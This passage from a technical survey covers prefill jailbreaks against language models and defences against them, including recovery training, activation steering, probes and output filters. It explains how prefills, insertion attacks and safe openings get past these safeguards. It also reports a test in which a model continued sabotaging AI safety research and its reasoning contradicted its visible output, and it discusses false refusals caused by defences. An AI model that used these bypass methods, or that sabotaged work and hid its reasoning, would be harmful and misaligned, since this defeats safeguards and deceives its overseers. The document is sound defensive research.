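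In the main test, two investigator models ran about 2,900 sessions based on roughly 1,450 scenarios. They could play the user, make up tool results and write turns in the tested model's voice. Another model scored each session from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures. One of these, full-turn prefill susceptibility, is how badly the tested model behaves after an investigator inserts complete harmful turns as if the tested model had written them.

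The full-turn measure differs from the prefill attack defined at the start, in which the model continues an open last turn. Anthropic considers the open-ended version more powerful and notes that outside users generally cannot use it on Claude Opus 4.6 or later models. Developers can still supply complete replies earlier in a conversation, so the full-turn measure covers what an outsider could still do.

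A developer can evidently make a model safer overall without making it more resistant to prefills. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to prefills as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. But its scores for cooperating with misuse overall were far better than Sonnet 4.6's and similar to those of the other two. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefills. Qwen3.5-4B likewise did very well against other jailbreaks but badly against a short prefill.

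For the same reason, the overall scores of later models are a poor guide to how they respond to prefills. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did better overall than Mythos 5 on the audit, and later placed Mythos 5.1 between the two. Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 could still be more susceptible to prefills than Mythos 5.

The audit scores do not translate directly into an attack success rate. They depend on which scenarios are chosen, and Anthropic treats them mainly as a way to compare models.

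The same system card reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute set up each model as a research agent and gave it a history in which it had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. An early version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a history, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research.

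Nobody in this test asked the model for harmful information, so the 14% isn't comparable with jailbreak success rates. It measures a related weakness, a tendency to continue harmful actions that appear to be the model's own. The institute says this could matter outside a test if, for example, a model drifted into harmful behaviour during a long task and then persisted in it, or if one misbehaving copy used prefills to spread its behaviour to others.

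Some of the supplied histories included reasoning in the model's earlier turns. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage from these histories, its reasoning was inconsistent with its visible output 69% of the time, which the institute treats as a sign of concealment. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8, but those three models continued so rarely that their percentages are probably based on only a few cases.

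The institute also warns that all the models could tell its tests from real use when asked to, so they may behave differently in practice. Which model wrote the supplied history can also affect such comparisons. In separate tests of destructive behaviour in coding tasks, Anthropic found that models were more likely to do damage when they continued their own transcripts, which researchers had picked because the model had misbehaved in them. Anthropic therefore averaged its results over transcripts from several models.

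### Imitated prefills after the removal

If a provider removes prefills, the attacker can no longer write the opening of the reply. In the formula, $s$ falls from 1 to the probability that the model writes the wanted opening itself, while $c$ stays the same. With $c$ at 0.65, as on DeepSeek V4 Flash with supplied reasoning, a message that got the model to write the opening 5% of the time would succeed in about 3% of cases, and one that did so half the time would succeed in about 33%.

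Li and colleagues found that simply asking a model to start its reply with certain words rarely works. More elaborate messages can do much better. Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without putting any text in the assistant's turn, so removing prefills would not have affected it.

A provider cannot easily ban imitated prefills by their form, because honest users need the same form. Anthropic recommends resuming an interrupted reply by quoting the earlier text in the user's message and asking the model to continue. An imitated prefill can have the same structure but quote text the model never wrote. To tell the two apart, the model or a separate filter has to judge the content of the quoted text.

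## Training models to recover from a harmful opening

Nobody can block prefills on a downloaded model, so its protection has to come from training. Recovery training adds examples that ordinary safety training leaves out, in which the reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. It changes the model's weights before release, whereas the defence in *J-Anchor* acts while the model is running.

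### The basic method

Each training example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The developer places the first $q$ tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the reply, where an attacker would put a prefill, and trains the model to write the refusal next. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{1:q}) = -\sum_j \log p(r_j \mid x, h_{1:q}, r_{1:j-1}).$$

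The loss includes only the refusal's tokens. The harmful tokens serve as context, so training does not reward the model for writing them. If the model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 2% after a harmful opening, that token adds 3.91 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.11. Later tokens are easier to predict because the refusal has already begun, so the first token gives the strongest training signal.

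Qi and colleagues introduced this method along with their account of shallow alignment. Developers have to construct the training examples because replies that start harmfully and then recover rarely occur naturally.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each containing a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They set $q$ to zero half the time, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, they also trained it on harmless instructions, with the original model's answers as targets. The harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in the loss.

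The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Deep inside a harmful answer, the original chat model's predictions had hardly differed from the base model's, and the trained model's predictions differed more.

The test requests were new to the model, but the prefills resembled the openings used in training. Each was the start of a harmful answer, with no safe text before it, and none was longer than the training openings.

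### Refusing at every position

Each of these examples switches from harm to refusal only once. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trained models to make the switch at every position in a harmful answer. They had found that existing models very rarely refused late in an answer. The chat version of Llama 3 8B refused 480 of 800 attacks, and only two of those refusals came after the fifth token.

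Their loss adds a second term to the basic method:

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{1:k}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p(s \mid x, h_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $k$ is a random length between zero and the full harmful answer, and $s$ is a single apology token. A 100-token harmful answer gives the basic method one switch from harmful text to refusal, while the added term gets 100.

Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples, then manually judged its replies to six attacks. The closest to a prefill attack, though not strictly one, was a text-completion attack, which removes the chat markers so that the model receives a passage to continue. In another, the model has to complete code, and the harmful request emerges only as it writes. The table gives the success rates for these two attacks and the average for all six.

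| Training | Text completion | Code | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| Basic recovery training | 25.0% | 88.0% | 47.3% |
| Apology token at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

Basic recovery training helped greatly against text completion but not at all against the code attack. Adding the apology token at every position helped against both, but it also gave the model far more training on switching to refusal. The gain may therefore come partly from the extra training rather than from the positions covered. A fair control would give the basic method the same number of switches to refusal, spread over more examples.

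A model that refuses late could still reveal something harmful first. When Yuan and colleagues counted any harmful step as a success for the attacker, the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model usually stopped before revealing anything harmful.

Yuan and colleagues also tried one attack with a safe opening. The prefill began with a refusal and then offered to answer anyway, to target a defence built around producing refusals. The model stayed safe on every request they tested. This is encouraging, but the attack used one fixed wording and stopped before any harmful content. An insertion attack, which adds a short harmful span after part of a refusal, would be a harder test. Yuan and colleagues warn that attacks designed around the defence could still succeed.

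### Matching the model's normal first word

Consistency training trains a model to respond in the same way to a request whether or not something has been added to manipulate it. For prefill attacks, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* takes the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply and trains the model to reproduce them throughout the prefill. For a prefill $\hat{y}$ of $k$ tokens, the main part of the loss is

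$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:j})\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. If the original model would open with a refusal 98% of the time, the loss pushes the trained model towards the same probability partway through the attacker's text. This resembles the apology token at every position, except that the target is the model's own usual opening. If the original model would have complied with the request anyway, the loss preserves that compliance. The researchers therefore added a small amount of training on ordinary refusals.

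The researchers trained the models on ClearHarm requests with 23 kinds of prefill and tested them on 50 request-prefill pairs based on AdvBench. They measured how much the prefill raised the compliance rate. After training, the increase fell from 52 percentage points to 0 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to 0 on Gemma 3 27B.

Two other versions tried to keep either the model's activations or its attention the same with and without the prefill. The activation version left the added compliance at 50% on Llama and 80% on Gemma, and the attention version left it at 46% on Llama and 36% on Gemma. Both versions compared only the prompt's tokens, where activations and attention are the same with or without a prefill, so training had no difference to remove.

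A score of zero means only that the prefill does not increase the model's compliance. In the same paper, the untrained Gemma 3 27B complied with about half of the ClearHarm requests without any attack, so a model could score zero on such requests and still give harmful replies half the time. The full compliance rates would show whether this happened. With 50 test pairs, the test could also miss an effect of a few percentage points.

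Nearly all the kinds of prefill used in training open with compliance, so the result gives little evidence about safe openings.

### Which positions the training covers

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to recover from a harmful opening can also recover when the harmful text comes later. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 256 sets that Qi and colleagues used, with an equal number of harmless examples in each batch. One copy learned from ordinary refusals, and another learned to refuse after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer.

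The remaining copy learned to refuse after an insertion attack. For each example, the researchers sampled 32 positions in the refusal, cut it at each one and added the same 50 harmful tokens. They then scored every resulting partial reply $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log p(h_{q+1:q+T} \mid \tau) - \max_c \frac{1}{|c|}\log p(c \mid \tau).$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to continue the harmful answer for another $T$ tokens. The second measures how likely it is to start refusing again, with the most likely of four short refusal phrases $c$. Both are averages per token, so the length of a phrase does not determine the score.

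Suppose that at one position the model gives the harmful continuation an average probability of 0.6 per token and the best refusal phrase 0.1. The score is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.1$, or about 1.79. At another position, where these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the score is about −0.22. Training uses the highest-scoring of the 32 positions, where the current model's harmful continuation is most likely relative to a refusal. That position can change as the model improves.

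The table gives the average success rates over three runs. "Openings" is the copy trained on harmful openings, and "insertions" is the copy trained on the worst insertion points.

| Harmful tokens | Insertion attack: refusals only | Insertion attack: openings | Insertion attack: insertions | Ordinary prefill: refusals only | Ordinary prefill: openings | Ordinary prefill: insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
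| 25 | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| 75 | 83.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 81.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings partly transfers to insertion attacks. At 25 tokens, it removed about three quarters of the successful attacks, although the model had never seen a harmful span after a refusal. Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the training transfers poorly therefore seems too harsh. But after this training, a refusal placed before the harmful text helps the attacker. Insertion attacks succeeded 13 to 15 points more often than ordinary prefills at every length, whereas the two attacks succeeded about equally often on the copy trained only on refusals.

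Training on insertions reversed the pattern. With 100 harmful tokens, ordinary prefills succeeded 21.2% of the time and insertion attacks only 5.9%. One likely reason is that the sampled positions start after the first token of the refusal, so every training example has at least a fragment of a refusal before the harmful text. Part of what the model learned may be to resume a refusal from earlier in the reply. Ordinary prefills contain no refusal to resume, and safe openings made of harmless text, which Lyu and colleagues did not test, don't either.

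The length of the harmful span matters as well as its position. Both kinds of recovery training used spans of exactly 50 tokens, and ordinary prefills succeeded roughly twice as often at 100 tokens as at 50. The models resisted 25-token prefills even better than 50-token ones, so they had not just learned to refuse at the fifty-first token. Lyu and colleagues suggest that varying the length during training, as Qi and colleagues did, might improve the results for longer spans, but they leave this for later work.

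The comparison does not show how much the selection rule contributes. A copy trained on one random insertion point per example would have covered the same range of positions without computing the 32 scores, and might have done nearly as well.

An attacker who knew how a developer had trained the model would choose whichever attack worked better. The next table gives the higher of the two success rates. It includes two more models, whose results each appear to come from a single run.

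| Model | 25 tokens: openings | 25 tokens: insertions | 100 tokens: openings | 100 tokens: insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18.4% | 6.5% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 1.9% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 13.8% | 24.8% | 29.2% |

By this measure, training on insertions is clearly better than training on openings for the Llama models, but no better for Gemma. On Gemma, it cut the success rate of insertion attacks at 25 tokens from 13.2% to 0.3%, but ordinary prefills succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after training on openings. The obvious next step is to train on both kinds of example.

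All these figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which could understate attack success against a model that has just learned to write those phrases. If the model apologises and then returns to the harmful answer, the search still counts the attack as a failure.

### Deciding before replying

*SHALLOWDEFEND* trains the model to write an assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse before it replies, rather than training it to refuse deeper into the reply. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The harmful ones spread a request over several messages so that no single message looks dangerous. In one version, a simple rule gives the model a reward of 1 if its final decision matches the conversation's label (harmful or harmless) and it also writes a reply. Without the second condition, the model could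 earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Another version uses the HarmBench classifier to judge the reply, and lets the model redirect the user as well as refuse.

The table shows the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, judged by GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Original | With the instructions only | Trained with the rule | Trained with the classifier |
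|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% | 87.6% |

Asking the model to assess the request and write a decision helped Llama a little and Qwen considerably, but most of Llama's protection came from training. The decision mattered more than the assessment. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama to assess the request without writing a decision, it resisted human attackers less well than the original model.

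All of those attackers wrote only in the user's turns. In a separate test on 104 requests, Ma and colleagues supplied a decision to refuse and then prefilled the first tokens of a harmful answer. This closely resembles an insertion attack, with the decision as the safe opening. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the decision's protection. The trained Llama model resisted short harmful prefills well and weakened gradually as they got longer. Training gave Qwen3-8B little extra protection, and none against longer prefills.

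The researchers did not intend the defence to stop an attacker who can write part of the model's reply. It is therefore less useful for open-weight models, where an attacker can also write the assessment and the decision. It is better suited to a hosted model whose provider has removed prefills, because the remaining attacks, including imitated prefills, must come through the user's message. The tests did not include imitated prefills.

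### Effects on ordinary use

General ability changed little in most of these studies. Qi and colleagues found that judges preferred Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before recovery training and 49.5% after. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B's average score for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness fell from 81.9 to 81.4. After consistency training on prefills, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

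Refusals of harmless requests rose much more. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The table shows the share of these requests that each model refused.

| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, apology token and basic recovery training | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| The same, with 200 borderline examples added | 18.8% | 18.0% |
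| Llama 3.1 8B, decision trained with the rule | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, decision trained with the rule | 7.2% | 26.4% |

Yuan and colleagues nearly solved the problem with the 200 borderline examples, but this raised average attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%. They took those examples from XSTest and tested on the rest of it, so the improvement may be smaller on borderline requests from elsewhere.

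ShallowDefend increased false refusals even though half of its training conversations were harmless. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on a second set of borderline requests rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. A model may not learn the boundary between harmless and harmful requests from ordinary harmless conversations. The model's scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, but those tests bypass the chat format in which the defence operates, so they were unlikely to detect a problem.

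Lyu and colleagues report no results on ordinary use or false refusals, and the consistency study did not measure false refusals in the models it trained against prefills. This is a gap in the evidence because a model that refused everything would score perfectly against attacks. *INSEP* adds that evasive or incoherent replies also count as safe when researchers measure only harm, so it scores coherence, directness and false refusals as well as harm.

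Recovery training might also interfere with legitimate prefills. A programmer who prefills the start of a JSON object needs the model to complete it, but consistency training teaches the model to go back to its usual first word. The training prefills all followed harmful requests, so this interference may not spread to harmless requests. General tests such as MMLU would not reveal it, but researchers could easily check by prefilling a few hundred harmless replies and counting how often the model abandons them.

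### New prefills and attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used new requests but kinds of prefill the model had seen in training. A stricter test would leave some kinds out of training, such as openings that imitate a system message, and then attack the model with those. *INSEP* includes recovery training as part of a defence against edits to a model's weights, and draws a new compliant opening for every request at each training step. That should keep the model from tying its recovery to one phrase, though every opening still begins by complying.

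The best evidence on attackers who adapt comes from tests against GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string to put in the user's message. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training reduced GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. Lyu and colleagues report that training on insertions reduced it from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests.

GCG adapts to the model but not to the defence. It usually tries to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement, and recovery training specifically makes that phrase a poor predictor of what follows. An attacker who knew this would choose a different target. Zhu and colleagues made GCG far more successful on Llama 3 by choosing better targets, so an unsuitable target may explain much of why the figures here are low.

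The equivalent test for prefills would be to revise the opening against the trained model until it worked, as Li and colleagues did with hosted models. None of the results for these defences comes from such an attack. Tailoring prefills to the trained model could well raise attack success rates, as it did on some of the reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested.

Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can also fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues found that their trained model kept more of its safety than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break that safety, although in several cases the attack success rate stayed below the original model's.

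## Defences that act while the model is running

Recovery training builds protection into the weights. A company that runs a model for other people can add more protection at the prompt, during generation and at the output.

### Monitoring the request

A monitor at the prompt reads the request before the model processes any of the reply, so a true prefill can't change its reading. The reading is the same whether the prefill is a refusal followed by a harmful span, a bare phrase of agreement, or empty.

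Kwon tested the harm probe as a monitor of this kind. It flagged every harmful request in the attacked set and none of the harmless ones. This result only measures how well the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and both kinds came from the same collections as its training examples. Many services already run a filter at this point.

The probe did much worse on the differently worded harmful requests in XSTest. Their average score was 0.49, just below the 0.5 needed to raise an alarm. A randomly chosen harmful request from XSTest scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 99.6% on familiar data. The probe raised false alarms on 12% of the harmless XSTest requests. When Kwon trained it on harmful requests from several sources, it caught more of them, but its false alarm rate rose to 64%.

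An imitated prefill and a complete reply that a developer inserts earlier in the conversation can both change the reading, because both are part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily at the end of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. Their result probably differs from Kwon's because their data came partly from a collection of jailbreaks, whereas Kwon's requests were plain.

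### Examples in the prompt

An older idea was to put examples of refusals in the prompt for the model to imitate. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, using nine open-weight models and a six-token prefill. On AdvBench, the examples lowered the attack's average success rate only from 62% to 50%, and on Vicuna 7B the attack succeeded slightly more often with them. The examples showed the model how to begin with a refusal, which was little help because the prefill had already supplied the beginning of the response.

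Examples in which the response starts to comply and then refuses, much like those in recovery training, lowered the average attack success rate to 11%. They helped less on SORRY-Bench, a broader set of 450 requests, where the rate fell from 57% to 40%. They also protected less well when the attacker added a jailbreak to the user's message, which raised the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 10% to at least 72%. With these examples, most of the models refused many more harmless requests.

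### Strengthening refusal during the reply

*J-Anchor* changes the model's activations to counter refusal-state erosion, the loss of the refusal signal over the course of a prefill. It uses the same scores as before, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless text.

1. The software records the refusal score $R_a$ and the harmfulness score $H_a$ at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This position, called the anchor, comes before the prefill.
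2. It takes the larger of the two scores in each of three layers and averages the results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the defence stays off and the model runs as usual.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal score, $T = \rho \max(R_a, H_a)$, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
4. At each token of the prefill, it compares the current refusal score $R_t$ with $T$. If $R_t$ is lower, it pushes the activations along the refusal direction in proportion to the gap.
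5. It continues to do this while the model writes, but only when $R_t$ falls below $R_a$.

The full method repeats this for several refusal directions in many layers. In an invented example where $R_a$ is 2, $H_a$ is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.2 by the end of the prefill, the gap is 5.8. Once the model is writing, a score of 2.5 triggers no correction, while a score of 1.5 triggers one based on a gap of 4.5.

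The paper describes this as restoring refusal, but the target is two or three times the original signal. The defence also uses the harmfulness score, so it can act when that score is high but the model's tendency to refuse is weak. A larger $\rho$ blocks more attacks and causes more false refusals.

### Checking the reply at intervals

Zhang and colleagues' Any-Depth Alignment checks the reply at intervals, such as every 25 tokens, without changing the activations. At each check, it makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds to it the markers that open an assistant's turn, where refusal is strongest.

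In the written version of the check, the model generates up to 20 tokens from the markers. If these tokens contain a refusal, the service stops the original reply and returns the refusal instead. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the activations at the markers, and the service stops the reply if the probe detects harm. In both versions, a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the next check.

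Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma 2 9B with 500 harmful tokens prefilled. The ranges cover four sets of requests.

| Defence | Share of attacks refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
| Written check | 79–94% |
| Probe check | 99.7–100% |

The written check also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% at the same length. The probe check stayed close to 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

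The probe check also remained much more effective than recovery training after later fine-tuning. After 50 training steps on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped more than 99% of those attacks after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, because it reused calculations the model had already made. A separate filter took almost half a second to process a 10,000-token reply.

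### Comparing the two methods

*J-Anchor* compares both methods on newer models. The table shows attack success on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, according to the HarmBench classifier. Without a defence, the short prefill succeeded on 65% to 83% of requests and the 500-token prefill on 90% to 92%.

| Model | Short prefill: J-Anchor | Short prefill: written check | Short prefill: probe check | 500 tokens: J-Anchor | 500 tokens: written check | 500 tokens: probe check |
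|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.9% |

All three methods stopped most attacks, and none was best on every model. False refusals are harder to compare because the two judges gave different results. Each cell in the next table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that a model refused, as judged first by WildGuard, a trained classifier, and then by a DeepSeek model.

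| Model | No defence | J-Anchor | Written check | Probe check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 5.6% / 5.2% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 6.4% / 6.8% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 16.0% / 15.6% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |

J-Anchor caused far fewer false refusals than the probe check on three of the four models when WildGuard classified the replies, but slightly more on all four when the DeepSeek model did. The DeepSeek model was instructed to count any real attempt to help as an answer, so it may have accepted helpful replies that the probe check cut short.

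The mathematics scores support that explanation. On two tests of 100 problems each, the probe check lowered Qwen3.5-4B's scores from 94% to 86% and from 92% to 80%, presumably because it stopped some solutions before they were finished. J-Anchor changed no model's score by more than 3 points, which could easily be chance, and the written check changed no scores.

The probes for Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 were new, because Zhang and colleagues had not released any for those models. Better probes might do less damage. Zhang and colleagues reported false alarms on only 0.4% of XSTest requests with Gemma 2 9B, but they counted just the probe's alarms, not the model's own refusals.

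J-Anchor also tested whether the direction of the push matters. On Gemma 4, pushes in random directions cut the short prefill's success rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, so disturbing the activations was enough. On the other three models, random pushes left success rates of 35% to 50% for the short prefill and 53% to 81% for the long one, far higher than with J-Anchor. The refusal direction therefore matters on those three models, but the Gemma 4 result is not evidence that restoring refusal stopped the attack.

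Neither study tested a prefill with a safe opening. J-Anchor sets its target before the prefill, so the position of the shift point should not affect it. Any-Depth Alignment should reach the harmful text at its next check. An attacker who knew about J-Anchor would probably try to disguise the request to keep the defence from switching on. J-Anchor should stay off for an ordinary harmless request and not interfere with a JSON prefill, but its study measured false refusals only without prefills.

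### Forcing the first token

Gu and colleagues proposed a defence that needs less computation. It fixes only the first token of the reply, using one that the model usually starts its refusals with. It can't stop a true prefill, because the attacker has already filled that position. Against an imitated prefill, it should lower $s$, the probability that the model begins with the attacker's opening.

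The researchers tested the defence against eight other attacks made through the user's message. On Vicuna 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 0%, but an attack that hides the request inside another task still succeeded 46% of the time. The defence increased the time per token by about 2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Forcing the first word also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming test from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after the researchers removed the added introductions.

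### Filtering the output

A filter that checks the complete reply can find harmful text wherever the shift point falls. But the service has to hold the reply back until the model finishes, or the user may read harmful text before the filter flags it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass. Other filters score every token, which is faster but gives them less context for each decision.

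A filter that checks only the start of a reply is easy to get past with a safe opening. For example, a filter that checks the first 50 tokens will miss harmful text that follows a 60-token safe opening. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a filter that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are, so it can intervene before harmful text appears. A safe opening could also mislead this kind of filter. Most replies that begin with a refusal stay harmless, so a forecast based on ordinary replies could be wrong when an attacker wrote the refusal.

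A filter that reads every token can still learn to ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained one on 478,532 replies, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Only 2.2% of the unsafe replies had any safe text before the harm, so the filter could do well in training by judging the request alone.

One test of the filter paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request. The filter handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, tossing a coin for each reply would score 25%, and a filter that looked only at the request would score zero because it would always give both replies the same verdict.

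Lenin and colleagues then trained the filter on another 106,043 replies, about half of them unsafe. Just over half of the unsafe replies began with safe text before turning harmful. The researchers averaged the weights of the original and retrained filters, which reduced false positives by 38% across six sets of test replies. The filter's average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful replies it catches with the share of flagged replies that are harmful, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100.

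The finished filter stops a reply when one token has a harm score of at least 0.975, or when two in a row each score at least 0.70. A refusal at the start doesn't count in the reply's favour, because the training labels mark text as unsafe from the point where the harm begins. This design makes sense against attacks that open with safe text, but the tests did not include prefills.

The operator also has to decide whether the filter should read the prefill. A filter that reads only what the model adds skips the attacker's safe opening, but it may have to classify the second half of an answer without the first. With an imitated prefill, the model writes the safe opening itself, so even this filter reads it.

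Zhang and colleagues tested two filters on true prefills, giving each filter the request and 500 tokens of harmful prefill. Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 91% to 95% of the attacks, depending on the set of requests, and IBM's Granite Guardian blocked 96% to nearly 100%. These were easy cases, since the prefills were long and harmful from the start. Llama Guard 4 also wrongly flagged 13.2% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU.

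### Combining filters

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) studies 15 defences, alone and in combination. All 19 attacks in the study worked through the user's message, so none was a true prefill. One was the original imitated prefill, the prefix injection that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. With five attempts per request, it succeeded on 4% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% of those to GPT-4o, no better than sending the requests unchanged (5% and 7%).

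Luo and Han tested the defences against five stronger attacks, including the elaborate message with a prescribed opening that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. The table shows three combinations they recommend. The second column gives the average relative reduction in attack success on two older models, and the third gives the relative loss in the quality of ordinary replies.

| Defences | Reduction in attack success | Loss of quality | Added delay |
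|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters on the request | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |
| Two filters on the request, two on the reply | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two on the request, a modified prompt, three on the reply | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

In the middle row, the request filters alone reduced attack success by 82.3% and the reply filters alone by 83.7%. If they missed attacks independently, together they would achieve a reduction of

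$$1 - (1 - 0.823)(1 - 0.837) \approx 97.1\%.$$

The measured reduction was 94.6%, which left nearly twice as many successful attacks as estimated. Some attacks that got past one set of filters were therefore more likely to get past the other. Still, using both sets together worked much better than using either alone. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced attack success by only 12.1%, in line with the weak results Xue and colleagues found for prefills.

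The middle combination also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reducing attack success by 92.3% and 96.1% respectively. It rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of harmless XSTest requests, while the models without filters rejected none. A true prefill could change how well the reply filters work, but the study did not measure this.

### Models that notice a prefill

A model might also protect itself by recognising that it did not write the start of its reply. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this ability prefill awareness. They distinguish detection, in which the model, when asked, says that someone else wrote the text, from resistance, in which it returns to its usual answer.

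The researchers asked models to choose between harmless options, such as tea and coffee, and kept the questions on which each model had a stable preference. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn. They avoided harmful requests because a model might reject harmful text without noticing that it was a prefill.

When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never identified its own text as inserted. Detection often made no difference to its answer. When the inserted text was at the start of the answer, as in an ordinary prefill attack, the model detected it but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion. Across all the models, insertion methods and directions, detection and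 resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

Detecting inserted reasoning and resisting it seem to depend on different signs. Claude models were much more likely to detect the reasoning when it was rewritten in another model's style, but the rewriting had no consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. In some tests on longer transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. Inserted text that imitated the model's style and formatting would probably be harder to detect.

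Models also rarely mention a prefill unless someone asks. In a separate test of 14 models, researchers replaced an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed out the replacement unprompted. G. and Lindsey told their models there was a 50% chance of a prefill and listed signs to look for, so their results show what a model can detect when told to look.

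Wang and colleagues found that warning a model about prefills in advance made it detect and resist them more often, but also made it disown more of its own text. An operator could add such a warning to the system prompt. The experiments used harmless preferences, so their results don't show whether the warning would make a model refuse after a harmful prefill.

### Who can turn the defences off

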